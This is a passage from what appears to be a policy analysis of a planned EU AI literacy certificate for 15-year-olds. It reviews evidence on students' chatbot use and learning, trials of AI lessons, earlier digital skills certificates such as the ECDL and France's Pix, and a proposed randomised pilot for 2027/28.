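The Commission could at least measure the overlap by giving pilot students a reading test as well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI literacy test has a reliability of 0.80 and the reading test 0.90, and that their scores correlate at 0.75. Chance errors make that correlation look weaker than it is. Dividing it by √(0.80 × 0.90) corrects for this and gives about 0.88, which would mean that the two tests rank students in nearly the same order. Schools could then predict most certificate results from reading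 scores they already have, and students who failed might need reading lessons more than lessons on AI.

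## Does teaching students about AI change how they use it?

Lessons can change how students use a chatbot for at least a couple of days, especially if the students practise on one. Nobody has yet shown that the change lasts until the next school term, or that students learn more because of it. The trials in secondary schools are also small, and the two most informative had 152 students in total.

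The Commission's plan makes sense if lessons make students more AI-literate, AI-literate students use AI differently, and using it differently protects their learning and judgement. Any of these can be false while the others are true. A student may learn in class that chatbots make things up and still paste homework into one because it is late at night. Another may check every date in a chatbot's essay and still learn little history, because the chatbot worked out the argument.

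### How much young people already use AI

In 2025, 64% of people aged 16 to 24 in the EU used generative AI, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals*. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus youth among top AI users as generative tools surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 44.2% of this age group used it privately, 39.3% for formal education and 15.8% for work. The education figure appears as "four in ten" in the European Commission's *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026). It is a share of everyone that age, including people who have left education, so the share among students must be higher.

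PISA 2025 is the better source for 15-year-olds. The OECD reports that, on average across its member countries, 14% of students never or almost never use AI chatbots for schoolwork, while 46% use them at least weekly to help them learn. The share who never or almost never use them is almost 40% in Japan but 4% in Vietnam.

Most students in the pilot will therefore have used chatbots for years before their first lesson on AI. The lessons would have to change habits that already save students time.

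### Better homework, worse exams

Whether students' AI habits matter depends on the difference between performance (the quality of what they hand in with AI's help) and learning (what they can do later without it).

Homework and exam scores can move in opposite directions when students use AI. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 secondary students in one Chinese county, using up to 30 months of school records. After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher and an assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. The losses were mostly among the roughly 80% of users who finished their homework suspiciously fast and did well on it. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had exam results similar to theirs.

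These losses are large enough to call for some caution. Students chose when to start using AI and reported the date themselves. The researchers compared changes over time, which removes fixed differences between students, but AI would still look worse than it is if a student lost interest in school and started using it in the same month. The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025, possibly because students or teachers were adapting without any certificate.

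Rismanchian and colleagues found a similar split in mathematics, according to FutureEd's *From the Field*. The share of word problems that students got right on supervised placement tests fell from about 80% to about 60% after ChatGPT appeared, while results on unsupervised tests improved. Scores on graphing problems did not fall, which makes a general decline in mathematics a less likely explanation.

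AI does not have to harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a new topic and write an essay, and randomly allowed or forbade them to use AI. A week later, those who had been allowed to use AI scored 0.21 SD higher on a test taken without it, enough to move a student from the middle of a group of 100 to about 42nd place. Students who had the chatbot write for them handed in much better essays at first, but the advantage was gone a week later. This comparison involves perhaps seven students, who chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so it is only a hint.

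Contractor and Reyes also collected six experiments in which researchers steered people towards using the same AI tool more thoughtfully. Later test scores rose in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. But most of the researchers changed the tool or the task, for example by making the chatbot withhold answers or requiring people to take notes. Only two experiments relied on written guidance, the method closest to a lesson. In Gallegos's experiment, guidance raised scores by 0.22 SD. In Franco and colleagues' experiment, students given guidance pasted fewer questions into the chatbot but did no better in the exam.

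Doing the thinking oneself is probably the habit that matters most for learning. Checking the chatbot's facts is useful for other reasons, but it does not replace that effort. The part of the AI Literacy Framework about deciding what to delegate may improve students' exam results more than the part about checking answers.

### What PISA 2025 adds

Students who never or almost never have AI draft their written assignments scored 509 points in science, while those who do so almost every day scored 481, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). The figures account for family background, and the article equates the gap with about a year and a half of teaching.

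The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* notes that non-users tend to come from poorer families, so wealth is unlikely to explain the gap. Earlier attainment might explain it, because students who find writing hard have more reason to ask for a draft, and PISA cannot show who was already behind when chatbots arrived. The pattern also depends on what students use AI for. Students who use it weekly "to help me learn" do about as well as non-users of similar background, while those who use it for this almost daily do worse.

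In answer to the PISA question most relevant to the certificate, about six in ten students said they had been asked in lessons to assess the quality of AI-generated information. The Star reported that, among daily AI users, those who regularly did such tasks scored 13 points higher in science. The OECD's *Executive Summary* likewise links frequent AI use to slightly better results when students have opportunities to develop AI literacy.

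However, a footnote in the full chapter reports that assessing AI output has no association with science scores on average once the OECD accounts for the background of students and schools, while assessing online information in general still does. Advantaged students are more likely to get the AI tasks, which may explain part of the 13 points. If a school gives these tasks only to its top science class, the students who do them will score higher even if they learn nothing from the tasks.

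The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* overstates the evidence when it says that PISA 2025 confirmed the experiments on constructive and mechanical use of AI. The PISA results are consistent with those experiments, but the survey mainly covered how often students used AI and for which tasks, and the OECD warns against inferring causes from the answers. *Friend or foe?* also calls for large, long-term studies in European schools, which more accurately reflects how much is known.

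### Do lessons raise AI literacy?

Teaching students about AI probably changes how they use it, but researchers often measure the effect by asking people to rate themselves. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an experiment with American adults, participants who played the part of a language model in training rated their AI literacy about 0.6 standard deviations higher than a control group did. That difference may reflect what they learned or just greater confidence.

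The adult trainees in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) did better on quizzes about the units they had just studied, but their scores on two broader AI literacy tests did not rise significantly. The groups were small (the first had 13 trainees), so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed.

Studies in schools have similar weaknesses. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) uses surveys from 205 students before a one-off workshop and 163 afterwards. If the less interested students skipped the second survey, the average would improve without anyone having learned anything. In Greece, *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) covers lessons about chatbots' made-up answers, but its main scales measure attitudes and anxiety.

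### Two trials that measured behaviour

This section discusses four recent studies of secondary students. Two measured what students did with AI's answers, and the other two relied mainly on what students said about themselves. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a workshop in a French school. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave Estonian students a text to read.

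| | Clerc and colleagues | Puppart and Aru |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 116, mostly aged 13–15 | 36, aged 18–19 |
| Assignment | Whole classes, by timetable | Individual students, at random |
| Lesson | Two-hour workshop with practice | Text that took about four minutes to read |
| Test | Six science problems with a chatbot, two days later | Eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, straight afterwards |
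| Main result | Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt: 59.2%, against 27.9% without the workshop (0.80 SD) | Accepted wrong advice: 48.7%, against 55.9% with a control text (0.25 SD, not statistically significant) |
| Other result | Average score out of 20: 11.4, against 10.3 (about 0.3 SD) | Ignored correct advice: 36.8%, against 19.1% (0.78 SD) |

The French result is the most encouraging one for the Commission because students applied what they had learned to a new task. In the workshop, they predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. None of the exercises resembled the science problems in the later test. Half the prompts suggested in that test left out important information, and students who had attended the workshop were less likely to use those prompts unchanged.

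The study has several limitations. The researchers assigned whole classes but analysed the results by student, so a difference between a few classes or their teachers could look like an effect of the workshop. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test. The students also had a chatbot throughout, so their higher scores do not show that they had learned more science. The researchers did not test whether students checked facts against outside sources, which is central to what Mînzatu wants from the certificate.

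The Estonian students who read the full text became more suspicious of recommendations but no better at judging them. Each student saw four correct and four incorrect recommendations. On average, those who had read the full text misjudged 3.4 of the eight, compared with 3.0 in the control group. They accepted slightly fewer incorrect recommendations but rejected nearly twice as many correct ones. They also felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, so a questionnaire alone would have made the text look successful.

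With only 36 students, the trial cannot rule out a useful effect. By a rough calculation, the reading could plausibly have reduced students' acceptance of wrong advice by as much as 0.9 SD or increased it by as much as 0.4 SD. Earlier experiments, mostly with adults, found that short warnings reduced overreliance. Still, four minutes of reading is a weak basis for a certificate. The contrast with the French workshop suggests that practice matters but does not prove it, because the two studies also differ in age group, task and design.

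How often students reject correct answers matters as much as how often they accept wrong ones. If only one in ten of the AI's answers were wrong and the Estonian students behaved as they did in the trial, those who read the text would misjudge 38% of answers, compared with 23% in the control group. Chatbots now make few mistakes in ordinary schoolwork, so teaching general distrust would often make students less accurate. In the field study *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), students ignored correct advice and got the answer wrong more often than they followed wrong advice.

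### When knowing more does not help

People who know more about AI do not always judge their own work with it more accurately. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues had people solve logic problems with ChatGPT. Participants generally overestimated how well they had done, and those who were more AI-literate overestimated by more, according to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*.

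This finding is weak evidence against AI lessons or the certificate, because the study measured AI literacy with a questionnaire in which people rated themselves. Someone who overrates their knowledge of AI may well overrate their answers too. The finding does give teachers a reason to have students estimate their own scores and then compare their estimates with their actual scores.

Knowledge may also affect how much people want to use AI. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found in cross-country data and six further studies that people who know less about AI are typically keener on it, because it seems more magical to them. If lessons make AI seem less magical, students might use chatbots less. That would be good for a student who has AI write every essay, but a student who could use it as a tutor might miss out on useful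 help.

The lessons might equally have no such effect. People who choose to learn about AI may already have been harder to impress, and adults who learned about it over years differ from 15-year-olds who took a compulsory course. Only a trial that gives lessons to some students and not to similar ones can separate these explanations.

### What media literacy lessons achieved

Media literacy teaching is the nearest comparison because it also aims to get students to check claims unsupervised, and researchers have studied it for much longer. In 2012, Jeong, Cho and Hwang combined 51 studies of media literacy lessons and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. The lessons changed knowledge far more than behaviour. AI lessons will probably do the same. If so, a certificate that mainly tests knowledge will make them look more effective than they are.

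Practising a specific skill seems to work better than general warnings. In a study of 499 American high school students by Wineburg and colleagues, those who had six 50-minute lessons on lateral reading (checking what other sources say about a website) improved more than a matched control group at judging online sources. The certificate could realistically include six lessons.

The best long-term evidence comes from the Indian state of Bihar, where Amar, Badrinathan, Chauchard and Sichart ran a field experiment with about 13,500 students in 583 villages. After a four-month course, students were better at telling true health information from false. The effect lasted at least four months and extended to the students' parents and to political claims, which the course had not covered.

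The effects of a serious course can therefore last, which is the most hopeful evidence for the Commission. But the students in Bihar mostly answered survey questions about what they believed and which sources they trusted. Checking a rumour also takes a student little effort, while writing an essay without a chatbot can take a whole evening. Lasting gains in judgement are more likely than lasting changes in how students do homework.

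### A pilot that could answer the question

The 2027/28 pilot could produce better evidence than all the existing school trials combined if the Commission plans the evaluation before it recruits schools. It would need to assign whole schools at random. Assigning individual students would be cheaper, but they would share what they learned with classmates in the other group.

A workable design assigns schools by lottery to three groups of 60. The first group teaches the lessons and offers the certificate, the second teaches the same lessons without a certificate, and the third continues as usual and gets the lessons a year later. Comparing the second and third groups shows the effect of the lessons, and comparing the first and second shows the added effect of the certificate. The schools can be volunteers, since all of them enter the same lottery, though the results might not apply to schools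 that would never volunteer. The lottery should be held separately within each country and type of school.

The number of schools matters more than the number of students. With two groups of equal size, the smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √[(4 / J) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)]

where J is the total number of schools in the two groups, m is the number of students tested in each school, and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. If ρ is 0.15, a plausible value, 120 schools with 40 students each can detect an effect of 0.21 SD. Testing 80 students per school improves this only to 0.20, while doubling the number of schools improves it to 0.15. The French workshop raised scores by about 0.3 SD after two days, and a lasting effect would probably be smaller, so 60 schools per group is close to the minimum. A test at the start would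 make the estimates more precise.

The timetable could look like this:

1. **Summer 2027:** The evaluators publish their main outcome and method of analysis, then assign the schools.
2. **Autumn 2027:** All students take a reading test and a short AI task.
3. **Winter:** Two groups have about six lessons, with practice on a chatbot.
4. **Late winter:** All students take a test of AI literacy, and one group can earn the certificate.
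5. **June 2028:** All students do a delayed behavioural test, about four months after the last lesson.

The delayed test should look like ordinary schoolwork. Students might get a history assignment and a chatbot with prepared answers, some of them wrong, without any reminder to check them. The software would record whether they opened another source, which errors they missed, which correct claims they rejected and how much of the text they had the chatbot write. A week later they would answer questions on the same topic without AI, as in Contractor and Reyes' experiment, to show whether better habits led to more learning. The evaluators would need consent to record students' activity, and they should correct the planted errors afterwards.

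Missing students could bias the evaluation's results. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a randomised trial of an AI tutor for English science exams, 929 students took the first test and 644 took the last. The control group lost 33.2% of its students and the tutored group 27.7%. Recruiting more students would restore the sample size but would not correct the bias if the weakest students drop out of one group more often. The evaluators should hold the June test in normal lessons and return to schools to test absent students. Testing before the summer also helps because many 15-year-olds change schools afterwards.

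If students who took the lessons know more about AI in late winter but use it like everyone else in June, the course teaches facts about AI, and the Commission should not promise parents more than that. If they check the chatbot's answers more often but learn no more history, the lessons need to spend more time on when not to use a chatbot. If the group with the certificate does no better than the group with lessons alone, schools could keep the lessons and drop the exam.

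## What happened to earlier certificates for digital skills?

Europe has two widely used certificates for digital skills: the European Computer Driving Licence, which test centres sell, and Pix, which France makes its students take. The Commission also tried to create one, the European Digital Skills Certificate, but it never got beyond a pilot. There is little independent evidence that any of them improved people's skills or job prospects.

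The table compares these three with France's new AI courses for students. The French entries mostly follow the education ministry's current rules, published in *Bulletin officiel n° 6 du 5 février 2026*.

| | Computer Driving Licence (now ICDL) | European Digital Skills Certificate | Pix certification | Pix AI courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | A non-profit foundation | The Commission, using DigComp | The French state, adapting DigComp | The French ministry and Pix |
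| Who tests | Accredited centres | Existing certification bodies, under the final plan | Schools supervise, Pix marks | Schools supervise a diagnostic quiz |
| Who pays | Candidates, employers or schools | Never settled | The state | The state |
| Compulsory for students | Not in general | No | Yes, at about 15 and 18 | Yes, at about 14 and 16 |
| Scale | Over 16 million people since the 1990s, by its own count | Pilot only | Two whole year groups annually | 1.5 million students planned for 2026 |
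| Who recognises it | Some employers and public bodies | Nobody | Schools and the university admissions platform | Nobody, as there is no certificate |

### The computer driving licence

APA's "KI-Führerschein" echoes the *Computerführerschein*, the German name for the European Computer Driving Licence (ECDL). A task force of CEPIS, a federation of European computing societies, developed the ECDL in 1995 from a Finnish certificate. A Commission expert group recommended it for use across Europe. The ECDL is now called the International Certification of Digital Literacy (ICDL).

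Candidates for the European Computer Driving Licence (ECDL) pay to register and take a separate test for each module, such as word processing, spreadsheets or IT security. They often work in simulated software, which makes the ECDL an early example of a performance test. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, its network covers more than 100 countries. Test centres earned money from each candidate, so they had a reason to recruit more, and the certificate spread without a law requiring it.

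The ECDL's syllabus doesn't name any company's products, but most courses teach Microsoft's. Similarly, a neutral learning outcome about checking a chatbot's answer could become a lesson on whichever chatbot the school has a contract for.

The ECDL Foundation, which ran the scheme, argued that people overestimate their digital skills and that training and certification improve their performance. Independent research supports the first claim. The effect of training and certification is harder to judge, because people who sign up for a course and an exam are probably more motivated than those who don't. Computer skills do seem to raise earnings. In *Returns to ICT Skills* (2021), Falck, Heimisch-Roecker and Wiederhold estimated that raising a country's skills from average to top level would increase earnings by about 8%. However, they measured skills with a test, so their result doesn't show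 that a certificate adds to earnings.

ICDL now sells a module called AI Essentials. On its sales page, ICDL cites the Commission's guidelines on AI in education and says that certification becomes "critical" for putting EU policy into practice. But it describes the guidelines as calling for ethical awareness, critical thinking and human oversight, and mentions no request for certificates. The page ends with invitations to get certified or become a test centre. The module may be good, but a sales page is poor evidence that students need to buy it.

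### The Commission's earlier certificate

The closest precedent for the Commission's role is its own European Digital Skills Certificate, which it planned for people of all ages. According to Centeno's *European Digital Skills Certificate Feasibility Study*, the original aim was a certificate that governments and employers across Europe could recognise, with levels matching those of DigComp. The Commission first consulted on the certificate in February and March 2021.

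In its 2023 factsheet *The European Digital Skills Certificate*, the European Commission promised to introduce the certificate in 2024. The pilot was still running, with results due in late 2023. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform advertised an online event for 7 December 2023 to present the results and the feasibility analysis.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, concluded in *Digital skills certifications* (November 2024) that employers and training providers showed too little demand, that the scheme would need substantial continuing funds, and that its costs would outweigh its benefits for the time being.

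By then the plan had also changed. The final *European Digital Skills Certificate (EDSC) Feasibility Study* describes a quality label for existing certificates instead of a new European one. One likely reason is that the market was already crowded. *Landscape of digital skills certification schemes in the EU* (Centeno, Cosgrove and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 schemes, with at least one available in every member state. Certification bodies had an interest in a label that would promote their products rather than a new certificate that would compete with them. CEPIS, which had created the ECDL, took part in the feasibility study.

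Few employers and certificate holders took part, so the study measured their demand only roughly. The low participation may suggest a lack of interest, or busy employers may have ignored a long consultation.

The project still led the Joint Research Centre to recommend adding learning outcomes to DigComp, and the 2025 edition includes them. The Centre's page on the certificate lists the project's studies. The AI Literacy Certificate could end the same way, with the Commission dropping it and countries using the learning outcomes.

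One advantage of the AI certificate is that schools can offer it without waiting for employers to ask for it. But it also lacks much of what the feasibility study found missing, including a body to run it, a way to approve issuers, and enough teaching to prepare people for the test.

### Pix in French schools

Pix is a French public body that runs a free website for practising and certifying digital skills. Its certification has 32 questions, which become easier or harder depending on the student's answers, and takes an hour and 45 minutes. It covers 16 competences, with an average of two questions each. The full test is enough to estimate a student's overall level roughly, but two questions are very few for judging a single competence.

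Schools organise the sessions, the platform marks the answers, and a group of experts working under Pix validates the results. The ministry expects students to reach level 3 of 8 at the end of lower secondary school and level 4 in their final year. To sit the test, students must first reach at least level 1 in five competences on the website.

Pix certification has no effect on any national diploma. Schools enter the result in the student's record, and final-year results also go to Parcoursup, the platform through which students apply to university. DANE Grenoble, a regional office for digital education, mentions Parcoursup, universities and CVs when it promotes Pix to schools. None of this shows that a Pix score has ever affected an admissions decision.

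Evidence on skills is also thin. French eighth-graders' average score in ICILS, the international test of digital skills, was 499 in 2018 and 498 in 2023. France made certification compulsory between those years. Germany's average fell over the same period. The comparison may be slightly encouraging, but the French students took ICILS about a year before their first certification, and the two countries differed in many other ways.

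Pix has also analysed the certification results of undergraduates in 2025 and found that 52% of third-year students were below the level proposed for the end of their degree. But Pix used its own test and standard. It also had no comparison group of students who hadn't used Pix, so the result can't show whether certification helped.

### France's AI courses

France has already added AI to Pix. In March 2026, Pix announced courses for 1.5 million students that year (Pix, 2026). That figure is roughly the number of students in the year groups concerned, so it is probably a target rather than a count of those who finished.

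Students take two courses at about 14. At about 16, students, including those starting a short vocational qualification, take two more. One course in each pair explains how AI works and the issues it raises, and the other covers using generative AI effectively. Each course lasts 30 to 45 minutes. Students first answer short questions, and their answers determine which interactive modules they get. The modules take five to ten minutes each and cover topics such as prompts, bias, data and environmental effects.

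The courses became compulsory in the 2025/26 school year, but the ministry gave schools until 2026/27 to introduce them fully. *Déploiement de Pix IA* (2026), from the Délégation de région académique au numérique éducatif in the Orléans-Tours region, comes from a webinar for school heads on 12 May, shortly before the 2025/26 school year ended. DANE Amiens, another regional office, tells its schools that the obligation starts in September 2026.

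These courses are compulsory in France, but students get no certificate for them. The Commission is planning a voluntary certificate, with no compulsory teaching. The French courses reach students who would never volunteer, but they last only about an hour at each age. That is shorter than the two-hour workshop that changed how French students used a chatbot two days later.

Since 2024, a separate French law has required schools to give students something close to an AI certificate: an attestation that they have learned about the proper use and risks of digital tools, including AI. Students get it at the end of the first year of lower secondary school if they answer at least half the questions correctly in each of two Pix courses, one on online safety and one on basic digital skills. Neither course is mainly about AI, according to the ministry's descriptions. Although the attestation mentions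 AI, it shows little about whether an 11- or 12-year-old can check what a chatbot writes.

### A signal to employers

A certificate can signal a person's skills to others or motivate people to learn. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained that employers can learn something about applicants from a qualification if it is easier to earn for people who have a skill than for people who don't.

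Suppose half of all 15-year-olds can properly check a chatbot's answer. On an easy test, 90% of them pass, but so do 60% of the students who lack the skill. If 100 students take it, 75 pass, and 45 of those have the skill. An employer who sees the certificate should raise the estimated chance that an applicant has the skill from 50% to 60%, which will rarely change a hiring decision. If only 20% of the students who lack the skill pass instead, the chance rises to 82%, but 45 of the 100 students fail. The Commission may have to choose between a certificate that most students can earn and one that is useful to employers.

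Certificates can help adults who are looking for work. Athey and Palikot ran an experiment with more than 800,000 people who had completed courses on Coursera, an online learning platform, and encouraged some of them to share their certificates on LinkedIn. Those who were encouraged were about 6% more likely than the others to report a new job within a year, and the effect was stronger for people who already had weaker job prospects.

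A 15-year-old who stays in school isn't looking for work. If Lena, the student from the Berlin Wall example, earns the certificate in June 2028 and goes to university, she may apply for her first permanent job in 2034. Employers can then look at her degree, internships and final school grades. A test of how she checked chatbots six years earlier will add very little, partly because the chatbots will have changed.

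The certificate could matter more to a student who leaves for an apprenticeship at 16, because a small firm has less information to judge applicants by. Even then, grades may matter more. Piopiunik, Schwerdt, Simon and Woessmann asked German personnel managers to choose between invented CVs, some of them for apprenticeship applicants. Good grades and social skills helped both sexes, while IT skills mainly helped women. If the Commission wants the certificate to help school leavers, it should ask firms that hire apprentices what it would need to show.

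### A reason to learn

For most 15-year-olds, the certificate will be useful only if it gets them to learn something or their school to teach it. Florence Biot, a French education ministry official, told an Assemblée nationale inquiry that Pix certification depends on regular practice. A test date gives schools a reason to schedule that practice but doesn't guarantee that they will.

A possible advantage in a job application years later is unlikely to motivate students much, because the reward is so distant. In *The Behavioralist Goes to School* (2016), Levitt, List, Neckermann and Sadoff offered American students rewards for improving on a test. Scores rose when students received the reward straight away, but not when they had to wait a month.

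The type of target also matters. Roland Fryer tested several schemes that paid students in American cities. Paying children to read books seemed to improve their reading, but paying students for higher test scores generally had no effect. One explanation is that children know how to read another book but not how to raise a test score.

These studies suggest dividing the certificate into small steps that students can control. For instance, a student might earn one part by checking three chatbot answers and explaining the corrections, get the result within days, and try again after more practice. Pix's visible levels offer some of this, but a single exam in June with results after the summer holidays would offer almost none. The rewards in the American studies were mostly money or small prizes, so the pilot would still have to test whether a certificate has a similar effect.

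### Who volunteers

When a test is optional, many capable students from poor families don't take it. Joshua Hyman studied what happened when Michigan required all public high school students to take a college entrance exam and paid for it. Before the change, for every ten poor students who took such an exam and scored well enough for college, another five would have scored well enough but didn't take one.

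Similar students could miss out on the AI certificate, for example because their school doesn't offer it, nobody encourages them to take part, or they have to stay after lessons. If the certificate also improves skills, uneven participation will widen gaps. Suppose 60% of students in advantaged schools and 20% in disadvantaged schools take part, and the lessons raise participants' scores by 0.3 SD. The average score then rises by 0.18 SD in advantaged schools and 0.06 SD in disadvantaged ones, so the gap grows by 0.12 SD even though every participant benefits equally.

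Whether gaps between students widen depends partly on who volunteers. If schools opt in and all their students take part, gaps may widen between schools but need not widen within them. If each student must sign up, both can widen. The Commission could reduce the problem by reserving pilot places for disadvantaged schools, holding the lessons and test during normal school hours, and charging nothing.

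Voluntary participation also has advantages. A school that doesn't believe in the certificate will probably teach it badly, and the Commission can correct mistakes more easily while few schools take part.

### When optional becomes expected

An optional certificate can become hard to refuse once most people have it. When only 10% of job applicants hold one, an employer learns almost nothing from its absence. When 90% do, the employer may suspect that the others failed the test, even if their schools never offered it.

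A government can also turn a certificate into a requirement. France introduced Pix's predecessor, the B2i, in 2000. Teachers awarded it by ticking off skills on a list, and from 2008 students needed it for the diploma at the end of lower secondary school. In Italy, school support staff used to get extra points on hiring lists for having a computer certificate. Since 2024, applicants for most of these jobs have needed a recognised digital literacy certificate to join the lists. ICDL says its certificate helps people qualify for some teaching jobs in Portugal, particularly teaching computing to adults.

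The AI certificate is unlikely to follow this path soon, because it has no agreed form and no known holders. The risk would grow if one country offered it to nearly all students and a neighbouring country offered it to only a few. Colleges that want to prevent this could state that applicants without the certificate will not be at a disadvantage.

### Taking the certificate to another country

Europass, the EU's free online service for CVs and qualifications, could make the certificate easier to use abroad. A school or ministry could issue it as a European Digital Credential, a file with an electronic seal that shows who issued it and whether anyone has altered it. A student could store the file in her Europass profile and send a link to a school in Lyon, which could check it without contacting her school in Cologne.

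The EU's rules for micro-credentials would tell the school in Lyon what the certificate means. A micro-credential records what someone has learned in a short course and shown in an assessment. In 2022, the Council recommended that each one include certain standard information. For Lena, this might be:

- her name, the title of the certificate, the issuer, its country and the date;
- the learning outcomes, such as using two reliable sources to correct a chatbot's answer;
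- the workload, for example six lessons or about five hours;
- the type of assessment, such as a supervised test with four tasks;
- how she took part, for example in person, and who checked the quality of the course and test.

Where applicable, it should also state the level in the European Qualifications Framework, an eight-level scale for comparing qualifications across countries. This may be difficult for such a short course, because countries decide which of their qualifications to place on the scale.

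The Council designed its approach mainly for lifelong learning and employment, but schools could use the same format. The issue date matters more than usual for AI, since a certificate from 2028 may have little relevance to the tools of 2032. The issuer could add an expiry date, but naming the version of the learning outcomes that the student met would be simpler.

Listing a certificate in Europass does not make it valuable. The ECDL Foundation points out that people can use its certificates as proof of skills in a Europass CV, but they can list many other courses there too. The electronic seal would prove that Lena's certificate is genuine, and the school in Lyon would still decide whether it has any value.

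## Can schools and teachers deliver it by 2027/28?

A few hundred schools could probably pilot the certificate during the 2027/28 school year if the Commission limits the pilot to a few countries and languages. Starting in September 2027 would be difficult because the Commission still has to write the learning outcomes, and teachers will then need materials and training. Offering the certificate to most of Europe's 15-year-olds would take years longer.

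### Counting back from September 2027

Euronews reported on 5 November that the EU had started work on the certificate. As of early December 2026, the Commission has nine months until most schools start the 2027/28 year. The dates in the table are estimates for a pilot with lessons starting in September and a test the following March.

| What has to exist | Latest sensible date | What exists in December 2026 |
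|---|---|---|
| Learning outcomes | March 2027 | The AI Literacy Framework |
| Agreements with ministries and schools | April 2027 | The Commission named no countries when it announced the pilot |
| Translated lesson materials | May 2027 | Classroom examples in the framework |
| Data protection arrangements | June 2027 | General EU rules, but no chosen software |
| Trained teachers | Early September 2027 | Guidelines that teachers can read by themselves |
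| Test and marking instructions | January 2028, after a trial in the autumn | A draft description of PISA's 2029 test |

The learning outcomes come first because almost everything else depends on them. The writers can start from the learner expectations and classroom examples that the European Commission published in June. But the framework took about 13 months to go from draft to final version, and at that pace, outcomes begun in November 2026 would be ready in December 2027. Selecting from an existing list should be faster, though consulting teachers properly would take up some of the time saved.

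The test doesn't need to be ready until students are ready to take it, and a small pilot makes it much easier to prepare. Suppose the Commission writes 12 tasks, enough for three versions of a four-task test, and uses them in three languages. Translating each task twice, independently, into each of the other two languages would take 48 translations, compared with 1,380 for an EU-wide test. To collect 200 responses per task in each language, the trial would need 1,800 students, or 72 classes of 25.

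Data protection could cause delays late in the process. Before students use a new program, the school or ministry has to know which company handles their answers, where it stores them and when it deletes them. EU law also requires a contract with that company and, if the risks to students are high, a written risk assessment. Rules on consent may differ depending on a student's age and country.

Using AI to mark the test would add legal duties. Software that grades students or looks for cheating may count as high-risk under the AI Act, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*. Having teachers mark the explanations would be simpler for a pilot.

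The Commission could make this easier by training teachers in autumn 2027, starting lessons in January 2028 and testing students that spring. Most of the work would then fall after the current Erasmus+ programme ends, so the Commission would need to secure the money early.

### How ready are teachers?

The European Commission reports that only 29.7% of EU teachers in the OECD's 2024 TALIS survey had taken part in training on AI for teaching and learning. In the same survey, an average of 36% of lower secondary teachers across OECD countries had used AI in their work in the previous year. The share was below one in five in France but about three in four in Singapore. Roughly three-quarters of the teachers who hadn't used AI said they lacked the knowledge and skills to teach with it.

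These figures are old for such a fast-moving subject, and more teachers have surely tried a chatbot since. A year later, most students in PISA 2025 said they had been asked to assess AI-generated information, which suggests that many teachers were covering part of the certificate's content, with or without training.

Neither survey shows how many teachers can teach students about AI. Teachers who use a chatbot every week to write worksheets may still be unable to explain why it makes up sources, and some who never use one may be excellent at teaching students to check a claim. A history teacher who has practised source criticism for ten years probably needs less training for the Berlin Wall task than a colleague who is merely good at writing prompts.

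Teacher training is also weak in areas that matter for the certificate. The September 2026 report from Eurydice, the network that describes Europe's education systems for the Commission, found gaps in teachers' preparation for using AI and assessing online information. According to the Commission's report on generative AI, cited in The Brussels Times' *Europe's classrooms face mixed results as generative AI reshapes learning* (2026), teachers need substantial training before they start work and throughout their careers.

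The shortage of teachers with AI training is less of an obstacle for a pilot than it seems. At the EU average, about 12 teachers in a school of 40 would have had some AI training by 2024. In the trial design, 120 schools would teach the lessons in the first year, which would take 240 teachers at two per school. The Commission and the ministries could give each of them a day of training and someone to call when a lesson goes wrong.

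Reaching every student would be harder. The EU has roughly 4.5 million 15-year-olds, or 180,000 classes of 25. If each teacher took five classes, the certificate would require 36,000 trained teachers, many of them in schools that already can't fill their vacancies.

### Where students already learn about AI

Eurydice (2026) covers 38 education systems and focuses on lower secondary schools, which most students leave at 14 to 16. Most of these systems teach digital competence at that stage, and around three-quarters (about 28) have a separate subject for it. Nearly two-thirds have a national strategy, guidance or policy framework that deals with AI, which leaves at least 13 without one. Even in systems with such a policy, students may not have had any lessons on AI.

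The timetable differs even between neighbours:

- **Austria** has a compulsory subject called *Digitale Grundbildung* (basic digital education), with at least one lesson a week for students aged about 10 to 14. The curriculum includes the possibilities and limits of AI.
- **North Rhine-Westphalia** has made computer science compulsory in years 5 and 6, at about 10 to 12. AI is part of one of the main topics.
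- **France** uses the short online Pix courses at about 14 and 16, which don't belong to a single subject.

Lena, at school in Cologne, would have had her computer science lessons before ChatGPT existed or when it was new. An Austrian student would have finished the compulsory subject a year before turning 15, the reported age for the certificate. Both would then need new lessons, and their schools would need to find someone to teach them.

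Some of this information already exists. An audit by NCCA (2025), Ireland's curriculum council, compares national policies, curricula, assessment, teacher training and access to AI tools. The Commission could use such comparisons to choose contrasting pilot countries, such as one with a compulsory digital subject and one without. It should also plan its own checks on the teaching, because Eurydice found that only a minority of education systems consistently include digital education in their quality assurance.

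### Estonia's AI Leap

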